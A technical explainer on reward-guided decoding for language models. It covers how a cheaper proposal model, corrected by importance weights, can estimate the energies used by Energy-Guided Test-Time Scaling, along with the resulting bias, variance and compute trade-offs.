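# Using a cheaper proposal model to estimate rewards under a reference model

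## Estimating reward under a reference model, and where the time goes

Reward-guided decoding steers a language model towards high-scoring answers as it writes, without retraining it. The score, or reward, may come from a second model that rates answers, from a check on the final result, or from a vote among the model's own attempts. Some of these methods pause partway through an answer, have the model finish it several times, and use the scores of these trial endings to choose which partial answer to continue. Generating the trial endings takes most of the computation. A smaller, faster model can write them instead, as long as importance weighting corrects for the differences between the two models.

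We want answers from the reference model, p_ref, but shifted towards higher reward. The proposal model, q, takes less compute to run and is used in place of p_ref. The argument for using q depends on how the time is spent when p_ref is used alone.

### The reward-tilted distribution

Pushing a model as hard as possible towards a high score tends to go wrong, because the score is only a stand-in for quality. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the typical pattern: true quality rises at first, then falls as the pressure on the score increases. The usual objective therefore charges for drift away from the reference model. For a prompt y and an answer x, the goal is the distribution p that maximises

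E_p[r(y, x)] − λ · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/p_ref) over answers drawn from p, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate. The reward temperature λ sets the price of drifting. The solution has a closed form, the reward-tilted distribution:

p_tilt(x | y) = p_ref(x | y) · exp(r(y, x)/λ) / C

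where C is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the maximum, substitute it back in. The objective becomes λ log C − λ · KL(p ‖ p_tilt), and since a KL divergence is never negative, nothing beats p = p_tilt. The same identity, which Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) use in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, makes the problem one of sampling: a method falls short of the best possible objective by exactly λ times its KL divergence from p_tilt.

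The tilt can be severe. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ = 0.1. Tilting then multiplies the probability of each correct answer relative to each wrong one by exp(10), or about 22,026. If the reference model is right 1% of the time, the tilted distribution is right about 99.6% of the time. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to approach this same optimum, p_tilt, while decoding methods keep the weights fixed and try to sample from it directly.

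### The energy of a partial answer

The difficulty is that the formula assigns a weight to each finished answer, whereas a language model has to choose its next token (a word or piece of a word) before the rest of the answer exists. Take a partial answer s and add up p_tilt over every finished answer that begins with s. The total is p_ref(s) · energy(s) / C, where energy(s) is the expected value of exp(r/λ) when the reference model completes s. Dividing the total for "s followed by token v" by the total for s gives the rule for the next token:

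p_tilt(v | s) = p_ref(v | s) · energy(s, v) / energy(s)

The tilted model is the reference model with each option reweighted by how well it is likely to end. Rohatgi and colleagues call the energy the tilted value function. If its values are exact, ordinary left-to-right generation samples exactly from p_tilt.

The average is over exp(r/λ), and the order of exponentiating and averaging matters. Suppose one opening leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and another 10%. At λ = 0.1, the ratio of their energies is about six to one, close to the ratio of their success rates. If the rewards were averaged first and then exponentiated, the ratio would be about 148 to one.

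Exact energies are generally impractical to compute because the expectation runs over every possible continuation. As Khalaf and colleagues point out, the number of continuations grows exponentially with the length still to be written, so drawing even one token correctly is prohibitive. The one exception, named in *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026), is when the whole output is a single token and one can score the entire vocabulary. An efficient exact method is also unlikely to exist in general. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) consider whether an answer ends at a given length, which is about the simplest yes-or-no property it could have. They construct a model that writes m random bits, which assign true or false to the variables of a logical formula, and stops immediately if the assignment satisfies the formula.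 The probability of stopping at length m + 1 is then the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. Computing it exactly requires counting those assignments, which is #P-hard and has no known efficient algorithm. This is a worst-case result about exact calculation, and it doesn't rule out efficient estimation.

The obvious approach is a Monte Carlo estimate, which samples K completions of the partial answer from the reference model and averages exp(r/λ) over them. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average for any K, but any single estimate may be far off.

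### Energy-Guided Test-Time Scaling

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ETS*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, build a decoding method directly on this estimate. Energy-Guided Test-Time Scaling (ETS) divides the answer into I stretches and performs one guidance step for each:

1. The reference model writes M candidates, each extending the current partial answer by one stretch.
2. It completes each candidate K times.
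3. The average of exp(r/λ) over a candidate's K completions is that candidate's estimated energy.
4. The method selects one candidate at random, with probability proportional to its energy, discards the others along with all the completions, and repeats from there.

The factor p_ref in the next-token rule needs no separate handling, because the reference model has already applied it by writing the candidates.

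Li and colleagues give a worked example from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Josh buys a house for 80,000 dollars and spends 50,000 on repairs, which raises the house's value by 150%. The task is to find his profit. The model is LLaDA-8B-Instruct, with M = 5, K = 3, I = 8 and λ = 0.1. ETS has no answer key here, so a completion's reward is 1 if its final answer matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. At the first step the most common answer is 70000. Two of the second candidate's three completions reach it, which gives an energy of (2 · 22026 + 1)/3 ≈ 14685. The fifth candidate has one match, for an energy of about 7343, and the other three have none, for an energy of 1 each. The second candidate, which is selected, is therefore twice as likely to be drawn as the fifth, while each of the others has roughly one chance in 22,000.

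The guidance makes a difference at the third step. Two candidates compute "increased by 150%" as 80,000 times 1.5, and none of their completions reaches 70000. A third adds 150% of 80,000 to the original 80,000, and all three of its completions reach 70000. This candidate has a one-in-two chance of being selected, and it is selected. From the fourth step on, every completion of every candidate ends in 70000, so all the energies are equal and the trials no longer distinguish between candidates.

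The example also shows two weaknesses. The first is that with K = 3 and a yes-or-no reward, an estimated energy can take only four values. A candidate that leads to the consensus answer 20% of the time will have no matches in three tries about half the time. Its estimated energy then drops to 1, which all but eliminates it if any rival has a match. The second weakness is in the reward, and a more accurate estimate of the energy would not fix it. The vote compares answers as strings, so "120,000" with and without a dollar sign counts as two different answers. Had the first step merged them, 120,000 would have beaten the correct 70,000 by four votes to three, and the energies would have favoured different candidates.

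Errors of this kind also build up over the guidance steps. Li and colleagues bound the total variation distance between ETS's output and p_tilt (the largest difference between the probabilities the two assign to any event) by a quantity of order I/√M + I·ε, up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the error in each energy. The bound shrinks with more candidates (M) and more accurate energies, and grows with more guidance steps (I). An upper bound could be pessimistic, but Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case in which a relative error of ε in the energies moves the output away from its target by an amount that grows with the square root of the number of steps. Even so, Li and colleagues found that ETS's accuracy rose with I in practice, and they recommend 4 or 8 steps.

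### Soft best-of-n

When I = 1, each candidate is a complete answer, so its energy is just exp(r/λ). The method simplifies to drawing n answers from the reference model and choosing one with probability proportional to exp(r/λ). This is soft best-of-n, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced and analysed. As λ approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-n, which always chooses the highest-scoring answer. As λ grows, the choice becomes uniform, which is the same as sampling from the reference model.

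Its output approaches p_tilt as n increases, with a KL divergence of at most log(1 + V/n), where V is the variance of exp(r/λ) under the reference model divided by its squared mean. Convergence is slower when good answers are rarer. With a yes-or-no reward and λ = 0.1, V is about 1 for a reference model that is right half the time, and ten drafts bring the bound below 0.1. For a model that is right once in a hundred tries, V is about 98, and bringing the bound below 0.1 takes roughly a thousand drafts.

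Rohatgi and colleagues compare sampling whole answers with sampling step by step, using rejection sampling, which keeps drawing until it accepts a draw. Sampling whole answers takes time proportional to the largest ratio of an answer's tilted probability to its reference probability. That ratio can reach 2^H for an answer of H steps, even when no single step's probability more than doubles. Selecting step by step avoids this exponential growth, which is the argument for intervening partway through, but it requires the energies.

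### The cost of writing and the cost of scoring

Li and colleagues count the tokens that ETS generates. Let d be the length of an answer. Over the whole run the candidates come to M · d tokens. The completions written at step i each cover what remains, a fraction 1 − i/I of the answer, and summing over the steps gives M · K · d · (I − 1)/2. The total is

M · (1 + (I − 1)K/2) · d

With M = 10, K = 3 and I = 8, the settings for the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on the MATH500 problem set, ETS generates 115 times the length of one answer. The candidates account for 10 of the 115. The other 105, or 91%, are completions that ETS uses only to compute scores and then discards.

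Elapsed time does not rise in proportion to the token count, because a processor can generate many sequences in parallel. ETS took 9.85 times as long as a single answer in the MATH500 run, and only 4.67 times as long on the HumanEval programming problems, with M = 20 and a token count of 230. But each guidance step has to wait for its candidates and then for their completions, so even with unlimited hardware the method must generate d · (1 + (I − 1)/2) tokens one after another if every answer runs to full length. For I = 8, that is the length of 4.5 answers, of which completions account for 3.5.

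Generating text takes time because most language models produce each token from the ones before it, so they must run once per token. When reading a prompt, by contrast, the model processes all the tokens simultaneously (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Reading is usually limited by how fast the chip can calculate, whereas generating is limited by how fast it can fetch data from memory. For a single sequence, the chip loads the model's weights, uses them for one token and has to load them again for the next. The arithmetic units sit idle during this loading, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

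A model can score a finished text in one pass because all the tokens are already there. The pass yields the probability of each token given its predecessors, and the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the log-probability of the whole text. The reference model can therefore score a 500-token completion in one parallel pass, whereas generating it would take 500 sequential passes. This makes a cheaper proposal model attractive, because q generates the completions and p_ref only computes the probabilities that the correction requires.

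The advantage is smaller than 500 to one. Scoring a token takes about as much arithmetic as generating one, so the speedup comes from better use of the hardware. ETS already uses the hardware fairly well, since it generates M · K completions at once and can share each load of the weights among them. According to *SPAD* (2025), generation in large batches shifts towards being limited by computation, as reading is. The shift is incomplete because each sequence keeps its own stored record of the preceding text, and fetching those records is limited by memory bandwidth at any batch size.

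Other methods run fewer completions. The sampler in *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mostly weighs partial answers by the rewards earned so far, and runs trial completions only when deciding whether to replace duplicated partial answers with low rewards. *The Model Knows, the Decoder Finds* (2026) trains a small predictor to estimate from the model's internal state what the completions would have shown. A predictor takes very little compute to run, but it needs training, and its errors do not average out with more samples as Monte Carlo errors do.

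### Two places for a proposal model

A proposal model can generate either the candidates or the completions. In the accelerated version of ETS, it generates the completions. The reference model still generates every candidate, so every word of the final answer comes from it. A poor proposal model can do harm only by distorting the energies and so making the method pick the wrong candidate. This arrangement also limits the time saved, because the reference model must still generate one full answer's length in sequence, and M times that many tokens in total, however fast the proposal model is.

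The other job is generating the text that the method keeps. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses a small model to draft each reasoning step. The large reference model scores the drafts and generates a step itself only when the method rejects the selected draft. This can eliminate nearly all of the reference model's text generation, but the final answer is then largely the small model's text. Reweighting can only choose among the drafts, so if the small model almost never writes the step that the reference model would have taken, that step will usually be unavailable.

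## Correcting for the cheaper model

A candidate's energy is an average over completions from the reference model, p_ref. If the completions are sampled from the proposal model, q, their plain average converges to a different number, because q produces good endings at a different rate. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving more weight to completions that are more likely under p_ref than under q, and less weight to those that are less likely.

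### Deriving the weight

Fix a prompt y and a candidate s, and let f(x) be any quantity that depends on the completion x. For the energy, f(x) = exp(r/λ). The expectation under the reference model is a sum over all possible completions:

E_ref[f(x)] = Σ p_ref(x | y, s) · f(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x | y, s) changes nothing:

E_ref[f(x)] = Σ q(x | y, s) · [p_ref(x | y, s) / q(x | y, s)] · f(x)

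The sum is now an average over completions from q, and the ratio in brackets is the importance weight w(x):

E_ref[f(x)] = E_q[w(x) · f(x)]

The only condition is that q must give nonzero probability to every completion that p_ref can produce. Otherwise, some of those completions will never appear in the sample, and reweighting can't correct for their absence.

Setting f(x) = 1 shows that the weights average exactly 1 under q, so they change how much each completion counts without changing the expected total weight. Both probabilities in the ratio are conditional on the candidate, so the candidate's tokens don't enter the weight. They need no correction because the reference model generated them.

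### The ETS-IS algorithm

Li and colleagues call the accelerated method ETS-IS, where IS stands for importance sampling. Its estimate of a candidate's energy is

Ê(s) = (1/K) · Σ w(x_k) · exp(r(y, x_k)/λ)

where the K completions x_1, …, x_K come from q. Both models' probabilities for each completion give its weight w. The rest of the guidance step is the same as in ETS: the reference model still writes the M candidates, and the estimated energies still set their chances of selection.

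Every term in the sum has the true energy as its mean, so the estimate is unbiased for any K. If q and p_ref are the same model, all the weights are 1 and the algorithm is ordinary ETS.

The derivation assumes that the reward is a fixed function of the answer. The majority vote that ETS uses when it has no answer key doesn't quite fit this assumption, because the winning answer depends on the sample. In ETS-IS, the votes come from the proposal model's completions. If the most likely answer under q differs from the one under p_ref, the vote can reward the wrong answer, and the weights on the energies can't correct this because they are applied after the vote. Weighting the votes as well would be the natural remedy, but Li and colleagues describe a simple majority. However, the vote doesn't seem to explain much of the accuracy lost with ETS-IS. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, ETS-IS scored 2.4 points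 below ETS when both used the vote, and 2.6 points below when both used the true answers as the reward.

### Two candidates

Suppose a solved problem earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, with λ = 0.5. A solved completion then contributes exp(2) ≈ 7.39 to the energy and a failed one contributes 1. From candidate A, the reference model solves the problem with probability 0.6, but the proposal model does so with probability only 0.2. From candidate B, both models solve it with probability 0.3. The true energies are

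energy(A) = 0.6 · 7.39 + 0.4 · 1 = 4.83

energy(B) = 0.3 · 7.39 + 0.7 · 1 = 2.92

so the method should select A with probability 4.83/(4.83 + 2.92), or 62%.

If the completions are sampled from q without a correction, A's average becomes 0.2 · 7.39 + 0.8 · 1 = 2.28. The method then selects A only 44% of the time, so it selects the worse candidate more often. Sampling more completions would not fix this, because the average would still converge to 2.28.

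To keep the arithmetic short, assume that the two models differ only in how often they solve the problem, so that all solved completions of A share one weight and all failed ones share another. (In practice every completion has its own.) The weights are 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a solved completion and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a failed one. The weighted average is

0.2 · 3 · 7.39 + 0.8 · 0.5 · 1 = 4.83

which is the true energy. B's weights are all 1, so its energy stays at 2.92.

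With K = 3, the estimates average 4.83, but no possible estimate is close to that value. About 51% of the time, the proposal model fails all three attempts at A and the estimated energy is 0.5, which is lower than the energy of 1 for a candidate that can never succeed. About 38% of the time, exactly one attempt succeeds and the estimate is 7.72, which is higher than the energy of a candidate that always succeeds.

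### Three sources of error

The example separates three errors that are easy to confuse because each makes A's chance of selection too low. The table compares ways of estimating the energies with K = 3. One column gives the chance of selecting A when A and B are the only candidates. The last column gives the chance of selecting a candidate like A from an unlimited pool in which half the candidates are like A and half are like B.

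| Energy estimate | A's average estimated energy | A selected, two candidates | A's kind selected, unlimited candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 4.83 | 62% | 62% |
| No weights | 2.28 | 44% | 44% |
| Weights divided by their sum within each candidate | 3.46 | 50% | 54% |
| Plain weights (ETS-IS) | 4.83 | 47% | 62% |

Leaving out the weight changes the distribution the method converges to, so using more completions or candidates won't help. The reference model still proposes the candidates, but the method selects among them by how well the proposal model q is expected to finish them. This does no harm if q's energies are all too low by the same factor, because selection depends only on their ratios. The error in the example arises because q is much worse than p_ref at finishing A but equally good at finishing B.

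**Normalising across candidates** turns energies into selection probabilities by dividing each energy by the sum over all M candidates. Unbiased energies don't give unbiased probabilities, because the average of a ratio is not the ratio of the averages. This is why plain weights select A only 47% of the time when there are two candidates. The error shrinks as candidates are added, and with ten of each kind the chance of selecting one like A is already about 61%.

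**Normalising within a candidate** means dividing by the sum of that candidate's weights instead of by K. This self-normalised estimate is a common default, but here it brings back part of the original error. At K = 1 the single weight cancels, and A's average estimated energy returns to the uncorrected 2.28. It is 3.46 at K = 3, 4.40 at K = 10 and 4.79 at K = 100. To leading order the bias is

−(1/K) · E_q[w² · (f − energy)]

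or about −3.83/K for candidate A. More candidates can't average it away, because every candidate like A has the same bias. With K fixed at 3, the chance of selecting one like A therefore levels off at 54%.

*BR-SNIS* (Cardoso, Samsonov et al., 2022) gives a general bound on this bias. For a quantity between −1 and 1 and K samples, the bias is at most 12κ/K, where κ is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. For candidate A, κ = 2, and after rescaling to energies of up to 7.39, the bound is about 177/K. This has the correct 1/K rate but is about 46 times the actual bias, too loose to be informative for three completions.

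Self-normalisation is necessary when the target distribution is known only up to a constant, as Cardoso and colleagues explain. Language models supply normalised probabilities, so ETS-IS doesn't need it. It can still help, because a self-normalised energy always lies between the smallest and largest values of exp(r/λ) in the sample. For candidate A at K = 3, it reduces the mean squared error from 25.0 to 8.3. It also does slightly better when A and B are the only candidates, selecting A 50% of the time instead of 47%. Once there are a few candidates of each kind, plain weights do better, because their error averages out and the bias from self-normalisation doesn't.

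### Few completions, many candidates

The plain estimates converge on 62% even though each one is very noisy. To see why, let g(s) be 1 if a candidate has some property and 0 if it doesn't. Given the estimated energies, the chance of selecting a candidate with the property is

Σ Ê(s_m) · g(s_m) / Σ Ê(s_m)

with both sums running over the M candidates. Divide the top and the bottom by M and let M grow. By the law of large numbers, the top approaches the average of Ê(s) · g(s) over random candidates and their random completions. For any given candidate, Ê(s) averages to energy(s), so the top approaches E_ref[energy(s) · g(s)]. The bottom approaches E_ref[energy(s)] in the same way. Their ratio is exactly the probability of the property under the reward-tilted distribution.

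The limit does not depend on K. The estimates only have to be unbiased and non-negative, since they serve as selection probabilities. Weights and exponentials are never negative, so ETS-IS meets both requirements with one completion per candidate. Each guidance step draws new candidates and completions, so the argument applies to every step.

Tran, Scharth and colleagues (2013) prove this result in *Importance Sampling Squared for Bayesian Inference and Model Choice with Estimated Likelihoods*, for models whose likelihood (the probability of the data given the parameters) can only be estimated. They write the estimate as the true value times a random factor u with mean 1, which in the notation used here is Ê(s) = energy(s) · u. They then treat each pair (s, u) as a single sample with a known weight, so ordinary importance sampling applies to the pairs, and averaging over u leaves the correct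 distribution for s. The theorem holds for any fixed number of inner samples, even one, as the number of outer samples grows.

An earlier version comes from particle filters, which track a hidden quantity with a population of weighted guesses, much as ETS weights its candidates. Fearnhead, Papaspiliopoulos and Roberts (2007), in *Particle Filters for Partially Observed Diffusions*, studied quantities that move randomly in continuous time, for which the exact weights contain an expectation over random paths that usually has no formula. They gave each guess a random positive weight whose mean was the exact weight. This is equivalent to an ordinary particle filter with some extra random variables, so the usual guarantees still apply. Existing methods approximated the motion by a series of small time steps, which biased the weights. As the computing budget C grows, the error of the random-weight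 filter falls in proportion to C^(−1/2), while the error of the time-step methods falls as C^(−1/3) or more slowly.

In Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples by making a long series of small random moves, accuracy also depends on whether estimates are kept or redrawn. The method accepts or rejects each move by comparing the target's density at the old and new positions. Andrieu and Roberts (2009), in *The pseudo-marginal approach for efficient Monte Carlo computations*, consider replacing those densities with importance sampling estimates. If the algorithm keeps the estimate for its current position until it moves, its long-run distribution is exactly the target, however few samples go into each estimate. If it draws a new estimate for the current position at every step, the long-run distribution is generally only an approximation. *Unbiased Markov chain Monte Carlo for intractable target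 distributions* (2018) gives the same requirement for the estimates, that they be non-negative and unbiased. ETS-IS uses each energy estimate in only one selection, so it has no need to keep or redraw them.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) applies the idea to language models, where the next token must satisfy a constraint. The simplest method draws tokens until one is valid, but it also needs an estimate of Z, the probability that a token is valid, to weight the partial answer. After finding the first valid token, the sampler repeats the search L more times and counts the rejections, n, across all L + 1 searches. L/(n + L) is an unbiased estimate of Z, while the more obvious estimate, the share of all draws that were valid, (L + 1)/(n + L + 1), is biased. With the unbiased estimate, the sampler can be used as one component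 of a particle method without changing the distribution that the method targets.

### What the noise costs

A consistent estimator converges to the correct value, but noise in the weights slows its convergence. *Bernoulli Race Particle Filters* (2019) proves that, for a large number of particles, a filter's variance is at least as high with estimated weights as with exact ones. Tran and colleagues find the same for importance sampling, where the variances are equal only if the weights are known exactly.

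A fixed amount of compute can be used for more candidates or more completions of each. Fearnhead and colleagues recommend more particles with one estimate each, because averaging several estimates for one particle reduces only the noise in its weight. A new particle reduces that noise and also adds another possible value to choose from. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that raising M improved ETS's accuracy more than raising K, and that K = 3 was a good compromise. The advice is less clear for ETS-IS, because each new candidate requires text from the slow reference model, while each new completion comes from the fast proposal model.

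Tran and colleagues, by contrast, advise erring toward too many inner samples. In their setting, using too many wastes effort at worst in proportion to the excess, while using far too few can make the estimates exponentially less efficient. The loss can be exponential because their likelihood is a product of many separately estimated factors, whose errors multiply. An ETS-IS energy is a single average whose variance is inversely proportional to K, so a small K is less risky. The variance at K = 1 can still be very large, though, if the two models differ much.

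### The 1/√K term in the error bound

Li and colleagues' main theorem for ETS-IS seems to contradict this. It bounds the distance from the reward-tilted distribution by a quantity of order I/√M + I/√K, up to logarithmic factors. Read literally, the second term means that even unlimited candidates would leave an error unless K also grew.

The term comes from the method of proof. The proof first shows that each energy estimate is probably within some ε of the truth, with ε of order 1/√K. It then assumes that every candidate's error could be as large as ε and in the most damaging direction, so the numerator of the selection probability rises by ε while the denominator falls by ε. Under that assumption, errors in different candidates never cancel, so adding candidates doesn't help. In the algorithm itself, the errors are independent and average zero for each candidate, so they do cancel.

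Cardoso and colleagues' bound confirms this and gives a rate when applied to candidates together with their completions. For one guidance step, the bias is at most 12κ/M, where κ is now the average squared energy estimate divided by the square of the average estimate. K affects this bound only through κ, which is larger when K is small, but the bias still goes to zero as M grows if κ is finite.

The worst-case argument would suit errors that do not average out, such as those of a trained predictor or of self-normalised energies. It is also relevant to small runs. Li and colleagues tested ETS-IS on Qwen3-8B with 10 or 15 candidates, and with so few, the noise from three completions can still noticeably distort the selection.

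### Reducing the bias of ratios

When a ratio of estimates is unavoidable, there are ways to reduce its bias without generating more text. The jackknife is the older of the two described here. Suppose an estimate from K samples has a bias of about c/K. Leave out one sample at a time, recompute the estimate from the remaining K − 1, and average the K results. That average has a bias of about c/(K − 1). The combination

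K · (full estimate) − (K − 1) · (average leave-one-out estimate)

has a bias of c − c = 0 to leading order, and what remains is of order 1/K².

For candidate A with three self-normalised completions, the jackknife raises the average estimated energy from 3.46 to 4.36, removing about two-thirds of the bias. But when one of the three completions succeeds, the jackknife's subtraction gives a corrected energy of 8.07, above the maximum possible value of 7.39. Applying the formula directly to selection probabilities can also give values above 1 or below 0, which need adjusting before the method can sample from them.

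*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses the jackknife in decoding. Its target is the model's distribution raised to a power α and renormalised, which favours answers that already have high probability under the model. This is a reward-tilted distribution with the answer's log-probability as the reward and λ = 1/(α − 1). At each decision, the method takes the eight most likely next tokens, samples eight completions for each and estimates a factor that corresponds to the energy. The completions come from the model itself, so there is no proposal model to correct for.

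The bias matters more here than in ETS because the method lists its candidates instead of sampling them. The error from dividing by the sum therefore can't average out over more candidates, and only more completions reduce it. Similarly, in the two-candidate column of the table, plain weights stay at 47% as long as K = 3. Ji and colleagues show that the jackknife reduces the bias from order 1/K to order 1/K², so the number of completions needed for a bias of ε falls from order 1/ε to order 1/√ε. In their tests on three models and three benchmarks, removing the correction lowered performance by 4.29% on average. The jackknife does not correct the biases from considering only eight tokens and cutting the completions short.

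BR-SNIS, Cardoso and colleagues' own method, takes a different approach. It divides the samples into small batches and processes them in rounds:

1. Put the current survivor (at the start, a draw from q) in a pool with a batch of new draws from q.
2. Compute the self-normalised estimate over the whole pool.
3. Choose the next survivor from the pool with probability proportional to weight, and return to step 1.

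The final answer is the average of the estimates from the later rounds. Over the rounds, the survivor's distribution approaches the target. If the survivor is an exact draw from the target, the self-normalised estimate over its pool is unbiased, even for a small pool. This is because including such a draw multiplies the probability of each possible pool by a factor proportional to the pool's average weight, and this factor cancels the denominator that caused the bias.

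BR-SNIS reuses the same samples and weights, so it adds little computation. Leaving more early rounds out of the average reduces its bias exponentially but increases the mean squared error. Cardoso and colleagues offset part of this increase by shuffling the samples, repeating the procedure and averaging the results. *Non-asymptotic Analysis of Biased Adaptive Stochastic Approximation* (2024) applies BR-SNIS to training, where it reduces the bias of the gradients for variational autoencoders, a type of generative model.

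BR-SNIS is a poor match for three completions per candidate. It needs enough samples for several rounds, and its guarantee requires a limit on the weights. If the largest possible weight is ω times the average and each pool holds N samples, the bound on the bias shrinks in each round by a factor of

(2ω − 1)/(2ω + N − 2)

For candidate A, ω = 3, and with pools of four the factor is 0.625. If the largest weight were 1,000 times the average, the factor would be 0.9985, and halving the bound would take hundreds of rounds. ETS-IS avoids the within-candidate ratio by using plain weights. It still divides by the sum across candidates, and Li and colleagues don't correct the resulting bias, relying on the number of candidates to keep it small.

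## How many cheap samples replace one from the reference model

The importance weights make an energy estimate right on average, but noisier. It therefore usually takes more than one completion from the proposal model q to match the precision of one from the reference model p_ref. How many more depends on where the two models differ.

### The variance of the weighted estimate

Write f for exp(r/λ), as before. With K completions from the reference model, the variance of a candidate's estimated energy is

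(1/K) · (E_ref[f²] − energy²)

Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, give the matching formula for completions from a proposal model:

(1/K) · (E_q[w² · f²] − energy²)

Rewriting the average over q as an average over p_ref removes one factor of w, so E_q[w² · f²] = E_ref[w · f²]. The variances under q and p_ref differ only by the w inside this average. A large weight therefore increases the variance most when the reference model generates the completion often and the completion earns a high reward.

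Candidate A from the two-candidate example is such a case. With λ = 0.5, the reference model solves the problem from there 60% of the time and the proposal model q 20%. A single reference completion has a variance of 9.8, and a single weighted completion from q has a variance of 75.1. Matching the variance of one reference completion therefore takes about 7.7 weighted completions from q, so K = 3 becomes K = 23. This increase reduces the chance that q finds no solution from 51% to 0.6%.

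The table varies the proposal model's success rate from candidate A and keeps everything else fixed.

| q solves A | Variance of the weights (χ²) | Variance of one weighted term | Cheap completions per reference completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.37 | 370 | 38 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| 40% | 0.17 | 26.0 | 2.7 |
| 60% (same as p_ref) | 0 | 9.8 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.077 | 0.008 |

The weights vary equally at 20% and at 90%, yet the estimates differ in variance by a factor of nearly a thousand. So χ² between p_ref and q can't be the right measure of cost. To find the right one, divide a weighted term by the true energy. The result, w · f/energy, is exactly p_tilt/q, where p_tilt is the reward-tilted distribution over completions of this candidate. Hence

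variance of the estimate / energy² = χ²(p_tilt ‖ q) / K

The number of samples needed depends on the distance from the tilted distribution to q. For candidate A, 92% of completions from p_tilt solve the problem, which is why a proposal model that solves it 90% of the time does so well. Re and colleagues state the general result that the proposal with the least variance is proportional to p_ref · |f|, which here is p_tilt. If we sampled from p_tilt, every weighted term would equal the energy, so one completion would be enough. A small model that is good at the task can therefore be a better source of completions than the reference model, even though its importance weights are uneven.

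### Success rate and wording

With a yes-or-no reward and a low λ, failed completions contribute almost nothing, and the variance separates into two parts. Let s_q be the proposal model's success rate, and let χ²_solved be the chi-square divergence from p_ref to q when both are restricted to solved completions. The variance of one weighted term, relative to the squared energy, is then

(1 + χ²_solved)/s_q − 1

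Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) show in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that the KL divergence splits the same way, into log(1/s_q) plus the divergence between the restricted distributions.

The example assumed that all solved completions have the same weight, so χ²_solved is zero. The number of completions from q needed to replace one from p_ref is then q's odds of failing divided by p_ref's. For candidate A, the odds are 4 to 1 under q and 2 to 3 under p_ref, so the ratio is 6. This is the figure at λ = 0.1, the value Li and colleagues use, and it is close to the 7.7 at λ = 0.5.

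Importance sampling from the proposal model is much less likely to work on hard problems. Suppose the reference model succeeds once in 100 tries and the proposal model once in 10,000. A thousand completions from the reference model contain about ten solutions, whereas a thousand from the proposal model have less than a 10% chance of containing any. If they contain none, reweighting them can't help. Beh and colleagues show more generally that if q hits an event far less often than p_ref does, there are always sample sizes at which plain sampling from p_ref works and importance sampling from q fails.

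### The break-even rule

For estimates of equal accuracy, cheap completions save time or money when

variance ratio × (cost of generating and scoring one cheap completion) < cost of one reference completion

With a variance ratio of 7.7, the proposal model saves compute only if generating and scoring one of its completions takes less than 13% of the compute needed for a reference completion. Scoring includes the pass in which p_ref computes the probabilities for the importance weight.

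Timings by Geuter and colleagues suggest that this target is hard to meet. On A100 processors, a reasoning step took 0.20 seconds with Qwen3-1.7B and 0.59 seconds with Qwen3-14B when each model generated one step at a time. The variance ratio would then have to stay below about 3, even if scoring the text under p_ref took no time. With 64 steps in parallel, the times were 3.01 and 4.75 seconds, which lowers the limit to 1.6. For the closer pair Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 7B, on H100 processors, the limit falls from about 2 for a single step to 1.1 for 256 in parallel. These times include a separate reward model, which takes a good part of the run. ETS with a majority vote has no such model, so its limit should be less strict.

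The rule compares completions of one candidate, but a guidance step depends on many candidates. In a pool where half are like A and half are like B, for which both models solve the problem 30% of the time, the average variance ratio is 4.6, so matching three reference completions per candidate takes about 14 proposal completions. Another option is to keep K = 3 completions per candidate and add candidates. Cardoso and colleagues' bound on the bias of a guidance step depends on κ, which grows with the spread of the energy estimates. κ is 1.27 with reference completions and 1.99 with proposal completions, so restoring the bound takes 57% more candidates, all written by the slow reference model.

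### Growth with length

Real completions are hundreds of tokens long, and two models that solve a problem equally often will still word the solution differently. A completion's weight is the product of the probability ratios of its tokens, each given the text before it. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, points out that the variance of this product grows exponentially with length.

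To see how quickly, suppose the token ratios are independent and χ² is the same for every token. The average squared weight is 1 + χ², and for independent ratios the averages multiply. Over T tokens,

1 + χ²(completion) = (1 + χ²(token))^T

(Independence is more than the formula needs. It also holds if each token has the same χ² whatever text came before.)

A χ² of 0.01 per token is a small disagreement. For example, p_ref might assign two words probabilities of 55% and 45% where q assigns each 50%. If every token had this χ², 1 + χ² for the whole answer would be about 160 at 512 tokens, the answer length Li and colleagues set for the Qwen3 models. If p_ref's split is 61% to 39% instead, χ² per token is about 0.05, and 1 + χ² over 512 tokens is about 7·10^10. The average χ² per token may be well below these figures, because many tokens in a solution are nearly forced and related models agree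 on them. But the result is very sensitive to that average, because the per-token factor is raised to the power of the answer length.

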